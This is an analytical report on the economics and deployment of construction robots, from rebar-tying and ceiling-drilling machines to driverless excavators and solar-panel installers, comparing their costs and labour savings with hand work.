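The robot tripled the cost of the straight wall and more than halved the cost of the curved one, but its own price had almost no effect on either result. The team assumed a $125,000 machine with a working life of 90,000 hours, or $1.39 an hour, which added less than $60 to the cost of a wall. At 2,000 hours a year, that life is 45 years, longer than any contractor should expect a robot to last. With *a* = 0.30, maintenance at 10% of the price and 75% utilisation, the same machine costs about $33 an hour. The assumption still hardly affects the comparison, because the higher rate adds only about $1,200, or 5%, to the cost of the curved wall.

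Setup matters much more. Before the robot could start, workers had to make a steel base in the shape of the wall, place position markers and calibrate the machine. For the straight wall, this work comes to about $7,300, or $1,670 per cubic metre. That is more than the entire cost of building the wall by hand, so using the robot would have been more expensive even if it had been free and worked instantly.

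The robot was cheaper on the curved wall because it avoided the custom-made foam formwork that a carpentry crew needs for a double-curved wall, which cost about $40,000 by the study's estimate. Wages were about $12,000 for either method in the study's cost tables, although the hours and pay rates listed for the mesh imply a figure nearer $9,000 for the robot.

The study charges the mould's full $40,000 to one wall, although such a mould can be used up to four times. If a building needs four identical curved walls, the cost of hand work falls from about $54,700 to $24,600 a wall, only slightly more than the robot's $23,300. Agustí Juan's break-even calculation allows for reuse. It charges the full price of the robot at the start and finds that an improved version, with a faster arm and automatic wire feed, becomes cheaper than hand work after about 25 walls. So the robot's advantage is in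 one-off shapes, but most walls are straight.

Together, those improvements would halve the time for the curved wall, from 75 hours to 37, but would cut the cost by only 19%, because the steel base, the concrete and the finishing would cost the same as before.

The *q* in the formula is also easy to overestimate, since machines seldom run at their rated speed all day. *Multichoice Modeling* (2026) describes a cost model from Hyperion Robotics, a Finnish firm that prints concrete elements. The firm calculates unit cost by dividing total daily cost by daily output. Preparation and finishing took 5.6 hours of each working day, and pauses to insert steel reduced the printer to 60% of its nominal rate. The firm made 0.96 elements a day, so each one cost slightly more than the total daily cost.

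### What a robot costs to buy

List prices are scarce and vary widely. Construction Robotics, which makes machines for bricklayers, charged between $75,000 and $500,000 in 2019, according to *How robots are changing the construction industry* (Alsever, 2019). If capital charges are 30% of the price and maintenance is 10%, the cheapest machine would cost $20 an hour at 75% utilisation. It would pay for itself by saving 24 minutes of a $50-an-hour worker's time in every hour of use, while the most expensive would have to replace more than two and a half such workers.

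TyBot, made by Advanced Construction Robotics of Pittsburgh, travels on rails over a bridge deck and ties the reinforcing bars where they cross. In 2020 it cost $796,000 and tied about 1,000 crossings an hour, according to Doyle's *TyBot, the Concrete Rebar Tying Robot* (2021). By 2024 the price started at $425,500 and the rate was 1,200 an hour, according to Equipment World's *TyBot 3.0* (2024). Both articles repeat the maker's estimate that a worker ties 150 to 250 an hour.

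If a worker costs $50 an hour and ties 200 crossings in that time, and one person supervises the robot, the 2020 machine breaks even at about 80% utilisation and the 2024 machine at about 34%, again not counting setup. The lower price accounts for most of the change. Even 34% may be hard to reach for a firm that builds few bridges. The robot follows a crew that places the bars and ties about a tenth of them to hold the mat together, so it can't work faster than the crew for long.

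Setting up the rebar-tying robot takes two workers and a crane operator up to four hours, according to Global Construction Review's *Rebar tying robot set loose on big Florida highway project*, though the newer model takes about two hours. Wages for a four-hour setup would be around $600, and the crane and truck cost extra.

On a small bridge in Wisconsin, TyBot made 17,823 ties in two shifts, at a rate of over 1,100 an hour, Construction Dive reports. The deck measured 7,775 square feet. Tying it by hand would take 89 hours of work and cost about $4,460. At the 2024 price and 50% utilisation, the robot and its supervisor would cost about $3,570, leaving $890 for delivery, crane and setup. If those cost $2,000, the contractor would lose money on this deck and would need one of about 17,500 square feet to break even. The maker's co-founder, Jeremy Searock, told Doyle that savings become straightforward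 from 20,000 square feet, but he was describing an earlier, more expensive machine, so the close agreement between the two figures is partly coincidental.

When the machine was new, Searock told Equipment World that customers typically recover their investment in about a year. That claim is harder to reproduce, because a buyer who paid $796,000 and saved $200 an hour would need nearly 4,000 hours of tying, or two full shifts all year. If labour cost $100 an hour, one shift would be enough, provided the robot was almost never idle.

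### Why vendors rent robots out or charge by the unit

Most of the risk in these calculations comes from utilisation, and a vendor can usually keep a machine busier than a contractor can. Suppose a contractor has 500 hours of suitable work a year for the $300,000 robot. Owning it would cost $240 an hour, more than the whole hand crew. If a vendor rents the same robot to three such contractors, it works 1,500 hours a year and costs the vendor $80 an hour. At a rent of $110 an hour, the vendor makes $30 and each contractor saves $40 compared with the hand crew. This works only if the three jobs fall at different times and are close together. Renting particularly suits small firms, since their workload rises and falls with the business cycle.

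Renting also lets a contractor try a machine whose real output is unknown, and it leaves the vendor with the loss if a better model comes out. Early machines often need the vendor's staff anyway. Built Robotics fits bulldozers and other heavy machines with self-driving equipment. In 2019 it charged a monthly fee, and its engineers worked with the contractor to program each job, according to Alsever. TyBot's lease included delivery, training and a technician.

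A vendor can base the rent on what the robot saves the contractor instead of on its own costs. Advanced Construction Robotics tied its lease price to local wages, and Searock told Doyle that the company could not charge New York rates in South Texas. At 1,100 ties an hour, the robot replaces four and a half workers, net of its supervisor. That is worth $225 an hour where workers cost $50, and about $113 where they cost $25. At the 2024 price and 50% utilisation, the machine costs $170 an hour in both places, so the vendor would do better to send it to New York. When the rent is based on savings, much of the benefit goes to the vendor, and the contractor may save only a modest amount even with an excellent machine.

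A contractor who rents a robot by the week or month still pays for days when it rains or the steel arrives late. A price per hole, tie or square metre moves that risk to the vendor too, and lets the contractor compare the robot directly with a subcontractor's bid. At $50 an hour for labour, a tie made by hand costs 25 cents. Supervising the robot costs about 4.5 cents a tie, so a contractor could pay the vendor up to 20 cents a tie, less the cost of setup. At 15 cents, the vendor would take in $165 for each hour of tying, which is slightly less than the machine costs per hour of tying at 50% utilisation and about $50 more than it costs at 75%.

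Customers may be more willing to take on the risk themselves once a machine has a track record. Advanced Construction Robotics began selling TyBot outright in 2024, after the robot had worked on more than 65 American projects. It offered its newer robot, which carries and places reinforcing bars, only as a service.

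## How far have driverless earthmoving and solar-farm robots got?

Earthmoving suits a robot better than most work on a site. An excavator repeats one short cycle hundreds of times a shift, usually in the open, where satellite positioning works. Loose soil has no shape to preserve, and if a rough cut ends up 5 cm too high, the next machine can remove the excess. Running the machine is also most of an operator's job, judging by Shahtaheri's figures from the Canadian site.

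Since August 2026, a few excavators have been doing paid work on American sites with nobody in the cab. Robots also drive piles and place panels on solar farms, where the ground is just as open and the work even more repetitive. The companies behind these machines have released many figures on money raised and project size, but few on how much work the machines did or how many people attended them.

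### How an excavator works without a driver

A person still decides what to dig. The site manager gives the system a plan that sets out the area, the finished surface and where the soil should go. The plan can include a geofence, a boundary in satellite coordinates that the machine may not cross.

The machine then has to locate itself and measure the ground. Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco company founded in 2024 by former engineers of the robotaxi firm Waymo, uses lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), GPS and motion sensors, according to Construction Dive. GPS places the machine on the site plan, and the angles of its joints show where the bucket's teeth are. Each scoop changes the ground, so the system has to update its map constantly, according to Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026), whereas a robot that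 drills ceilings doesn't have this problem.

The system chooses where to dig next by comparing the present surface with the planned one. A poor choice can leave a ridge that the machine cannot reach later, or undercut the bank it stands on. For each scoop, the system has to coordinate four movements: swinging the body, raising or lowering the boom, extending or retracting the arm, and curling the bucket. The soil's resistance varies from scoop to scoop, and a buried boulder can stop the bucket.

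If the soil is leaving the site, the machine swings over a truck, empties the bucket and repeats until the truck is full. At 2 cubic yards per scoop and 24 seconds per cycle, filling a 20-cubic-yard truck takes ten scoops, or four minutes.

Bedrock's sensors cover the full circle around the excavator, which stops if a person or object comes too close and pauses if the system detects a fault, Construction Dive reports. It starts again by itself once the area is clear, according to The Rundown's *Bedrock's autonomous excavators target construction's operator shortage*. Trucks have to pull up alongside to collect the soil, so the excavator cannot stop for everything, and the system must distinguish a truck that belongs there from a surveyor who has wandered in.

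Kevin Peterson, Bedrock's chief technology officer, says in Oitzman's *Bedrock Robotics' first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (2026) that the company's system checks whether it is making progress and alerts a person if it is stuck. A person working remotely may be able to choose a new place to dig, but a machine that has sunk into mud needs people on site.

Many machines may also need help at once. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco's holiday traffic and made the jam worse. Bedrock's chief executive, Boris Sofman, told Construction Dive that excavators are less exposed to surges in requests for help because they work on sites all over the country. Being spread out helps with crowds and storms, but not with a software fault, which could affect every machine running the same version.

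### Grade control, programmed digging and learned control

Many excavators and bulldozers already have GPS grade control, which compares the position of the bucket or blade with a digital design of the finished ground. It shows the operator how much to cut, and some versions hold the blade at the right height automatically. Grade control can reduce surveying and rework, but an operator still has to drive, choose each scoop and watch for people. Construction Equipment's *Construction's Autonomous Future Starts with Operator Assist Functionality* (2026) credits operator-assist functions, from grading to obstacle detection, with measurable benefits on sites today.

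In programmed digging, engineers write the whole digging cycle as rules. For example, the machine might lower the bucket to a set depth, pull it in until the hydraulic pressure reaches a limit, then curl, lift, swing and empty it. This works well in a long, straight trench through uniform soil. Boulders, wet clay and badly parked trucks each need more rules. But when the machine does something odd, an engineer can read the rules to find out why.

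With learned control, a program works out the movements from examples or trial and error. Sofman says in Oitzman's *Bedrock Robotics announces autonomous excavation milestone* (2025) that Bedrock had no engineers writing software that specified how to operate an excavator. The company trained a model to imitate the best operators, and the model produces a path for the machine much as a language model produces words. Several experienced operators taught the system on one site because each digs differently, according to ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project*.

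Gravis Robotics, a Swiss competitor, trains its models largely in simulation, according to The Next Web's *Gravis Robotics has raised a $200M Series A led by SoftBank*. The models can make mistakes there without breaking anything, but simulated soil never behaves exactly like real soil.

A learned controller may handle a boulder that a rule-based controller has no rule for. But it is harder to inspect, so buyers have to judge it mainly by its track record.

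### Bedrock's excavators, from supervised work to empty cabs

Bedrock first tested its system on a real site in November 2024. A year later it announced that its excavators had moved more than 65,000 cubic yards of earth and rock for Sundt Construction, which was preparing a 130-acre factory site in the American Southwest. The excavators loaded trucks driven by people, who stopped beside them as they would for a human operator. The excavators worked autonomously under supervision, as part of a testing period that lasted about a year.

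Sundt planned to move about 700,000 cubic yards on the site, and its project manager told ENR that Bedrock's machines made up about 10% of utilisation there. At the 300 cubic yards an hour in the truck example, one excavator would need about 217 hours to move 65,000 cubic yards, or 18 of the site's twelve-hour shifts. Waiting for trucks would add to that, but the job would still take one machine only weeks. The result shows that the system could do a real job repeatedly, but that is too little work to show much about rare failures.

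Automating the excavator would not have removed most of the crew either. If four trucks serve one excavator, the job needs five operators, and automation replaces only one of them. The project manager said another reason to automate it was that the best operators do not enjoy months of repetitive loading in remote places.

On 17 August 2026 Bedrock announced that its excavators were working with nobody in the cab. *Autonomous excavators are digging with empty cabs* (Knutsson, 2026) describes commercial earthwork on active sites in Texas and Nevada. The first projects were a water treatment plant in Nevada with Sundt, a Texas site of several million cubic yards with Champion Site Prep, and a job of 1.2 million cubic yards with Zachry Construction. Those volumes are for the whole projects, and The Rundown notes that Bedrock has not established how much of the earth its own machines moved.

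The excavators do the early, rough part of earthwork. Peterson listed clearing, cut and fill (digging out high ground to build up low ground), preparation for foundations, and the big rough cuts that come before detailed work. More delicate digging was only beginning. In August, night work and other machine types, such as bulldozers and dump trucks, were still only planned. In late October, the Arizona contractor Haydon, a customer, was still planning to test the system on trenches, which must be dug to an exact line and depth.

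Bedrock markets its system as a retrofit kit that can be installed on an existing excavator within a day, without permanent changes. In August, however, it was deploying only new machines that it had fitted out and tested at its headquarters. Peterson expected the system to be running on partners' equipment by the end of the year. Contractors who already own excavators want to pay only for the kit. But retrofitting their older machines may be harder, because Bedrock's system depends on signals about the machine's condition, and older excavators may have worn parts or lack the right sensors.

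In October 2026 Bedrock raised another $600 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion, up from $1.75 billion in February, according to *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers* (Dina, 2026). Its total funding is now nearly $1 billion. The company said its customer volume had more than doubled since 2025, with new contracts in Minnesota, Missouri and Georgia. Investors evidently expect a large market, but they could still be wrong about how soon the machines will need little help.

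### What "rare" intervention might mean

Bedrock says its first machines are approaching human productivity, measured in cubic yards per shift, and that people rarely have to intervene remotely. It has not published output per attended hour, an intervention rate, or any record of incidents or near misses.

"Rare" human help could mean very different things in practice. An excavator that takes a scoop every 24 seconds takes 1,800 in a twelve-hour shift. Somebody has to step in 18 times a shift if 1% of scoops need help, and about twice if 0.1% do.

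A contractor also needs to know how much labour the machine still requires, as well as how many cubic yards it moves per shift. Suppose it works at 90% of an operator's pace. If it needs ten minutes of help per hour, work that used to take an hour of labour takes 11 minutes of labour. If somebody has to watch it all the time, the same work takes 67 minutes, more than before. Maintenance and coordinating the trucks would add to both figures.

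Useful safety figures would be the hours a machine worked near people, how often it failed to stop, and how often it stopped for no reason. Needless stops affect safety because crews lose patience with them and may look for ways round the safeguard. A few months on a handful of sites would be too short to measure the rate of serious accidents. If operators had one serious accident in every million hours, for example, a fleet of 50 machines each working 2,000 hours a year would take ten years to work that many hours.

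### Trenches and runways

Gravis sells a wider range of assistance. Its equipment bolts on top of an ordinary machine (Thibault, 2026, *Autonomous equipment tech firm Gravis Robotics raises $200M*). Operators can stay in the cab and follow 3D guidance, or step out and supervise several machines, according to The Robot Report. The machines also survey the site as they work.

Fortune (2025) reported that by November 2025 Gravis's machines were in use in seven countries and the company was testing autonomous excavation with the contractor Taylor Woodrow at Manchester Airport. Some of the machines in use may still have drivers, because Gravis's products include guidance for a person in the cab. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, put $200 million into the company in August 2026.

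Gravis claims productivity gains of up to 30% over manual operation, but one of its partners, Morgan Sindall Construction, called the robotic excavator "as productive as a skilled machine driver", according to Startups Magazine. Both statements can be true if the gain comes from less surveying and rework, or if the comparison is with a less skilled driver. It's impossible to tell whether either explanation is right without knowing the hours worked by everyone involved.

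The best-described European case involves trenching, which Bedrock's customer had yet to test. In June 2026 the Swiss construction company KIBAG began using an excavator from the Korean manufacturer Develon, equipped with Gravis's system, at a former quarry. MHW Magazine's *Real-X excavator marks major step towards autonomous construction* describes it digging with an empty cab and no remote control. Its task was to dig a trench 300 m long, 6 m wide and 3 m deep. That comes to 5,400 cubic metres if the sides are vertical, or about a ninth of what Bedrock's machines had moved by November 2025. The site manager was pleased with the early results, though a technical supervisor still had to oversee the machine. The arrangement was possible because KIBAG owns the land. Swiss rules for autonomous machines in public spaces, such as a village street, are unclear.

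Built Robotics, the American firm that was already fitting self-driving equipment to heavy machines in 2019, has concentrated on solar farms. Sacra's investor profile *Bedrock main rival to Gravis* reports that the company claims more than 20,000 autonomous hours, mostly in piling and trenching. That is about what ten machines would work full time in a year. It's a longer record than most competitors have, but it covers a narrow range of work, and the figure doesn't include how many people attended the machines.

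In September 2026 Caterpillar, which makes many of the machines that these companies modify, announced a partnership with FieldAI, a robot software developer, to bring more automation to its equipment (Thibault, 2026, *Caterpillar partners with FieldAI for equipment automation*). A manufacturer can install sensors and controls at the factory, while a retrofit company has to add them later. If Caterpillar does this well, contractors may have less reason to buy a kit from another company.

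Rollers are easier to automate than excavators because they compact soil by driving up and down in overlapping lanes for a set number of passes, whereas digging requires judging how to take each scoop. *Autonomous Equipment Creeps Even Closer to Conventional Jobsites* (Raczon, 2026) reports that one operator supervises three driverless rollers on a new runway in Puerto Rico. If each roller keeps up with a driven one, the job needs a third of the usual operator hours. Operator hours are a more useful measure than whether the cab is empty, because they include the supervisor's time.

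### Why mines and dams came first

Driverless haul trucks have worked in mines for about a decade, but excavators pose a different problem. In *Our investment in Gravis Robotics*, the venture capital firm Pear VC says the hard part of excavation is what happens at the tip of the bucket, not driving around the site. Pear VC has money in Gravis and gains from making the problem sound difficult, but the distinction is sound, because an excavator has to push into material whose resistance cannot be known beforehand, while a haul truck follows a road and avoids contact.

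Mines also suit driverless trucks better than building sites do. One company controls the roads, the traffic rules and who may enter, and the same trucks run between the same places for years, so engineers can map the route once and spread the cost over many trips. A building contractor finishes the earthwork in weeks or months and moves to another site, with other subcontractors and often a street next to it.

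Long hours also make the saving larger. A truck that ran all 8,760 hours of a year would need more than four full-time drivers, whose wages at $50 an hour would total $438,000. An excavator that works one shift needs one operator, at about $100,000 a year. A control system that costs $150,000 a year would easily pay for itself on the truck but lose money on the excavator.

Among construction projects, large dams come closest to these conditions. At the Naruse Dam in northern Japan, the contractor Kajima has used automated dump trucks to bring in a mix of cement and gravel, bulldozers to spread it and rollers to compact it. A few people in a control room oversaw more than a dozen machines. Bedrock hopes to build a similar coordinated fleet, but Kajima's machines repeat the same layers on a closed site and do not have to dig. Most building sites need less earth moved, in more awkward places,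 and are finished before such a system has recovered its setup cost.

### Robots on solar farms

Building a large solar farm involves thousands of nearly identical operations on open land, which suits machines. Workers mark out the positions, distribute steel piles, drive them into the ground, attach the mounting frames, place the panels and connect the wiring. According to *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research*, the piles must end up within millimetres of their intended positions, and modern panels are near the limit of what one person can safely lift. Panels are also rigid and uniform, which makes them easier for a robot to handle than most building materials.

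Companies have tackled nearly all of these steps separately. Bechtel, a large American contractor, has used Built Robotics' excavators to dig trenches on solar projects in Texas, and has used autonomous pile drivers on other projects. On a solar farm in western New York, driverless loaders from the engineering company Moog brought panels to the installers.

The contractor Mortenson worked with the Italian manufacturer Orteco on a machine that distributes piles, and used it on a project in West Texas. Mortenson says the machine can free up to 80% of the workers who normally mark the drop-off points and deliver the piles, according to Cadalyst's *robots are coming to a construction site near you*. Few of a site's workers do this job, so the saving across the whole site is much smaller. If ten of 200 workers do it, the machine frees at most eight of them, or 4% of the workforce.

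Placing the panels has attracted the most competitors. The American power company AES developed Maximo, a robot that lifts panels and places them on their frames. In 2024, AES set a target of 100 MW installed by 2025, or about 167,000 panels if each is rated at 600 watts.

Another American firm, Terabase Energy, has an automated installation system called Terafab. In November 2026, the Spain-based power producer Matrix Renewables was deploying the second version of Terafab on part of a 457 MW project in Texas, according to *Spanish IPP deploys automated solar installation platform at 457 MW Texas project* (2026). The size of that part matters more than the 457 MW figure, which is the capacity of the whole farm.

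More companies are entering the field. The engineering firm Burns & McDonnell has agreed to use robots from Gritt on large solar farms (Ojha, 2026, *Burns & McDonnell, Gritt partner on AI-powered solar construction*). TrinaTracker, part of the Chinese panel maker Trinasolar, launched a panel-placing robot called Buildex in September 2026 (Renewable Energy Magazine, 2026, *TrinaTracker launches Buildex and Aurora robots for automated PV construction and O&M*). A panel maker could in principle design the panel, frame and robot to fit one another, which a robot company cannot do alone.

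The same month, the Californian firm Planted raised $31.8 million to expand its fleet, about a twentieth of Bedrock's October round (Proctor, 2026, *Planted Raises $31.8 Million to Accelerate Autonomous Solar Deployment*). For years, small machines with one repetitive task had the most success on sites, but this is beginning to change, according to Thibault (2026, *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites*). The largest sums in 2026 went to heavy equipment.

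Solar robots need to work in fleets to make much difference. If one robot places 60 panels an hour, a 457 MW farm with 600-watt panels needs about 12,700 robot hours, or slightly more than six robots working 2,000 hours each. How much labour they save depends on the crew around them. A robot that places 60 panels an hour with five attendants places 12 per worker-hour, the same rate as a four-person crew placing 48 an hour by hand. The megawatts a machine has installed show that it has moved beyond demonstrations, but they don't measure the labour it saves. There seems to be no independent count of panels per worker-hour with and without a robot on the same site, nor any published intervention or injury rate.

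### Does faster construction produce solar power sooner?

A solar farm earns nothing until it can send electricity to the grid. The developer has to apply for a connection, wait for the network operator to study it, and often pay for new equipment or wait for a new line. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* cites long-distance transmission lines in the United States as a case where better machines would not be enough, because regulation and local permits are the main limit on building them. While a farm waits for its connection, placing its panels faster does not let it sell electricity any sooner.

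The value of speed therefore differs greatly between projects. A 100 MW farm running at an average of 25% of its capacity produces about 18,000 megawatt-hours a month, worth about $730,000 at $40 per megawatt-hour. If the grid connection is ready, using robots to finish a month early lets the developer start earning that income a month sooner. If the substation won't be ready until June, finishing in April instead of May brings in no extra income, and the developer may have paid for the panels earlier than necessary.

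This is a reason to doubt that robots will speed up the spread of solar power, but a weaker reason not to use them. A contractor with a fixed connection date still has to pay a crew, and may struggle to find one in a remote part of Texas. The robot is worth buying if it cuts worker-hours or prevents lifting injuries, and work could start later and still meet the date. A delayed grid connection can also leave the robot idle if the contractor has to postpone the job.

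## Which robots work on buildings under construction?

The robots that do paid work on buildings under construction are mostly single-task machines, smaller than those used on earthworks and solar farms. Their tasks include printing the floor plan, drilling ceilings and sanding drywall. Earthworks and solar farms have open ground and a satellite signal. A building has less of both as it rises, and its floors fill up with materials, ladders and other trades' crews.

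*Safety, quality, schedule, and cost impacts of ten construction robots* (Brosque and Fischer, 2022) is the widest comparison of such machines with hand work. Students from Stanford University and the University of Lima matched ten robots with 11 contractors on 12 projects. Over nine weeks, they used figures from the contractors and the robot companies to work out what each job would take with and without the robot. Many of the results are therefore estimates for a particular project rather than timings of both methods on one site.

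On average, the robots reduced repetitive and physically awkward work by 72% and cost by 13%. The cost results were far apart:

| Machine and task | Change in cost | What drove the result |
|---|---|---|
| CivDot, marking survey points outdoors | −84% | 5.5 hours for 600 points, against 57 by hand |
| Exyn drone, inspecting a warehouse roof | −51% | Finding damage early, which avoids repairs |
| Obayashi's vehicles, moving pallets | −41% | A night shift for the robots |
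| Liftbot, hoisting scaffold parts | −33% | Four workers instead of ten |
| TyBot, tying reinforcing bars | −29% | Two workers instead of six, at $100 an hour |
| Canvas, finishing drywall | −8% | Shorter drying times |
| JaiBot, drilling ceilings | +6% | High rent and wages of $30 an hour |
| SafeAI loader, hauling soil | +13% | Low speed and one operator per machine |
| Spot, scanning rooms | Up by less than 30% | A single scan, with no repeat visits |
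| ShoulderX, supporting a worker's arms | +73% | No measurable saving from fewer injuries |

The average depends heavily on which machines are included. Without the surveying robot and the drone, the other eight save roughly nothing on average. If ShoulderX, a wearable frame that automates nothing, is also excluded, the remaining seven save about 10%. The robots made the work 2.3 times as fast on average, but the median was only 1.4, because the surveying robot was about ten times as fast as hand work and raised the average. Most of the machines on site also each needed their own operator nearby.

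### Printing the floor plan

A layout robot drives across the bare slab and prints lines in ink to show where interior walls will go, along with door swings and written notes. When this is done by hand, two workers locate points with a total station and join them with chalk lines, and several trades may repeat the work on every floor.

HP's SitePrint, which is about half a metre long, works from a drawing file whose three layers hold the lines to print, the known obstacles, and the reference points for the total station. An operator sets up the total station, selects an area on a tablet and steers the robot around unexpected obstacles. People still have to prepare the drawing and build the walls.

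Caputo and colleagues compared HP's SitePrint robot with hand layout in a room of 9.17 square metres, with three trials of each method. The robot took 39 minutes and hand layout took 35, because the robot needed 15 minutes of setup instead of eight. But if one operator replaces two workers, the labour falls from 70 minutes to 39. HP charged 20 cents per square foot, or $19.74 for the room, so the robot was cheaper only if a worker cost more than about $38 an hour.

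The robot printed about 15% faster than the workers marked. At those speeds, and with a single setup, its total time would have matched theirs at around 20 square metres. That gain is far smaller than the "ten times the productivity" that HP advertises as a maximum. HP quotes a drywall contractor whose robot finished seven or eight rooms while four people finished two or three. The robot therefore finished about three times as many rooms, which becomes ten times or more only if the count is per person and a single operator ran the robot. A large open floor should suit the robot better than Caputo and colleagues' small room did, but HP's example comes from a customer's first day with the machine, so it is weak evidence too.

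The prints were also less accurate than advertised. Two prints of the same layout differed by up to 6.35 mm, which was the tolerance the workers had to meet by hand.

The best-known rival is FieldPrinter, made by the Californian company Dusty Robotics, which began selling the service in mid-2020. Dusty Robotics (2024) gives an accuracy of 1/16 inch (1.6 mm). The company told Robotics 24/7 (*Dusty Robotics Raises $16.5M Series A for Construction Automation*) that, on a 13-storey block of flats, it did layout work in one day that the client had allowed five days for. Layout is often on the critical path, so the days saved matter, but the five days come from a schedule, which may include some slack, rather than from timing a crew.

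Dusty's figures on use are difficult to reconcile. According to The Robot Report, its printers marked more than 25 million square feet in the first three months of 2022. At that rate, they would have passed 250 million by October 2024, when the company gave its running total as more than 100 million. Either use fell, the company counted differently, or the true total was far above 100 million. Even the lower figure covers thousands of buildings, which makes layout robots the clearest case of indoor construction robots in regular commercial use.

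Both products were still active in 2026. HP (2026) describes SitePrint in a datasheet from a reseller, and The Infinite Loop's *What robot makers learn from the people using their machines* (2026) includes Dusty among companies that adapt their robots to users' feedback.

### Drilling ceilings and lift shafts

Pipes, ducts and cable trays hang from the ceiling on rods, and each rod needs a hole in the concrete. A worker normally drills it overhead from a lift, in noise and falling dust. Hilti's JaiBot, the tracked machine from the positioning tests, drills these holes at positions taken from a building information model. The model has to be more detailed than usual, because it must show every hanger as well as the pipes.

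An operator drives the JaiBot from one zone to the next. In each zone, the robot drills every hole within reach and marks each one with a pattern that shows which trade needs it. Workers still set the anchors, fix the rods and hang the pipes.

Brosque and Fischer estimated the effect of a drilling robot on a three-storey health centre in Phoenix. The robot and its operator could drill 500 holes a day, compared with 300 for the mechanical, electrical and plumbing crews together. Drilling labour fell from 1,840 hours to 437, but the total cost of drilling rose by about 6% because renting the robot cost $15,000 a month and a worker cost only $30 an hour. The published figures imply about $45,000 for rent and other charges. On that basis, the robot would break even if a worker cost about $32 an hour, and at $50 it would cut the total cost by about a quarter.

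The estimate assumes that workers would otherwise drill all the holes, but the contractor often placed inserts in the slab before pouring the concrete, which would leave about 5% of the holes to drill afterwards. On a job with 10,000 holes, the JaiBot would drill those 500 in one day, and renting it for a month would cost $30 a hole.

The production model weighs 820 kg, so it needs a crane or a large lift to change floors. It also needs a fairly clear floor and a flat ceiling between 2.65 and 5 metres high. In Sukel's *The Future of Construction* (2025), Brosque advises contractors to consider such practicalities before they choose any robot, including where to charge and store it and whether it is worth putting up scaffolding just to get it upstairs.

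Ceiling drilling is one of the few indoor tasks with several commercial machines. Hilti rents the JaiBot to contractors, and BuiltWorlds' *Construction Tech Conference 2025* (2025) included a case study of its use on active sites. Three Baubots from a competitor, the German fixings maker Fischer, drilled more than 9,000 holes in a motorway tunnel, some of them 7.5 metres up, according to SOLID's *Robotik am Bau*. The Construction Index's *Fischer robots at work in Frankfurt* (2026) reports that Fischer's robots were drilling in a Frankfurt office building in June 2026 for the contractors Strabag and Züblin.

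A lift shaft needs similar holes for the bolts that hold the guide rails. Drilling them by hand means working above a long drop. The Swiss lift maker Schindler developed R.I.S.E, a robot arm on a platform that a hoist pulls up the shaft. The robot scans the wall, avoids the reinforcing bars, drills the holes and sets the anchor bolts. Fitters install the machine in the shaft, keep it supplied with bolts, and afterwards mount the rails and the lift.

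Schindler uses its R.I.S.E robot for its own installations, so the company that pays for the machine also controls the shaft work and gets the benefit. Other robot makers lack this advantage. A tall shaft repeats the same few holes at every level, so one setup covers many of them. There seem to be no public figures comparing worker-hours per shaft with and without the robot.

### Tying reinforcing bars

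To start TyBot, a supervisor enters only the pattern of the reinforcing bars and how many crossings to tie. A camera finds each crossing as the robot travels along its rails. Ironworkers still place the bars, reload the wire and tie the crossings the robot cannot reach.

TyBot's best results come from bridges. For a bridge in Louisiana, Brosque and Fischer estimated that the robot would do 72% of the tying work that makes ironworkers bend down, and that the share of faulty ties would fall from 5% to between 2.5% and 3%. But the contractor had allowed a week for each span, so the robot would have worked only one or two days a week.

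The same study looked at a data centre in Switzerland, which is closer to an ordinary building. The crew would have had to put up temporary rails, and columns and more complicated steelwork stood in the way. TyBot's share of the bending work fell to 33%. The students also assumed, without data, that getting round the obstacles would slow it only from 1,000 ties an hour to 900.

Contractors can rent or buy TyBot, but its size and rails limit it to large, flat decks. Smaller machines may suit buildings better. The Japanese firm Ken Robotec makes self-driving vehicles that tie reinforcing bars, and the German company BauMotor resells them in Europe, according to Sifted.

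### Finishing drywall, plastering and painting

Canvas, a San Francisco company founded in 2017, built a robot arm on a mobile platform that sprays joint compound onto drywall and sands it smooth. It works on boards that workers have already hung, and it doesn't need material of an exact shape. Two laser scanners map the room, and force sensors keep the sander pressed evenly against the wall. An operator must attend to it for about 30% of its running time.

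At the time of Brosque and Fischer's study, Canvas worked as a subcontractor and sent five to seven drywall workers with one or two robots and an operator. A conventional crew has about five people. The work took half as long, largely because the new way of applying the compound shortened the drying time, so the gain was not all due to the robot. In half the time, five workers and an operator use 60% of the labour of a five-person crew, and seven workers and an operator use 80%. The contractor saved 8% after paying Canvas.

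The method also gave the contractor the smoothest standard grade of finish for what the next grade down usually costs, and kept workers away from 95% of the heaviest sanding dust. However, it wasted 50% more compound than hand work. Mobility Engineering's *Drywall Finishing Robots Accelerate Construction Schedules* (2025) reports a larger gain in speed, with the work taking about two days instead of five to seven.

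In January 2026 JLG Industries, an American maker of lifting platforms, announced that it had bought Canvas for an undisclosed sum. According to ENR's *JLG Acquire Canvas, Maker of Drywall-finishing Robotics Platform*, Canvas's staff are staying in San Francisco as JLG employees, and JLG plans to combine the drywall-finishing technology with its own lifts. JLG had talked to Canvas since 2017 but did not want to back a company that acted as a contractor, and became interested only once Canvas had a compact machine for tradespeople to operate. Heavy Equipment Guide reports that JLG has since exhibited the robot as its own product. A company that already supplies lifts to building sites can sell and service a robot more easily than a start-up can, but the sale does not show whether Canvas was profitable.

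Painting requires similar movements, since the machine keeps a spray head at a steady distance from a large flat surface. *Robots painting and laying tiles revolutionize construction in Singapore* (The Nation Thailand, 2024) describes a robot in Singapore that paints the walls of a flat after a separate scanner has mapped it, a job that would otherwise take two workers. The Israeli company Okibo makes a mobile robot that coats and paints walls and scans the surfaces itself, so it depends less on an accurate building model. People still have to mask windows, supply the paint and finish the places the arm cannot reach.

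The most detailed numbers on wall finishing come from *Implications of construction robots for on-site lean construction* (Hu, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a case study of one plastering robot in Singapore. The job covered ten flats, each with 120 square metres of plaster. It took three workers with or without the robot. The robot's crew was an operator, a plasterer for the corners and edges, and a general worker.

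Plastering took 32 hours with the robot and 160 by hand. Areas of loose, hollow plaster fell from 0.503% to 0.023%. The reported 82% reduction in time includes 20 hours of preparation for the hand method but none for the robot, on the grounds that the robot can plaster while people prepare other rooms. If the 20 hours are counted for both methods, the reduction is still 71%.

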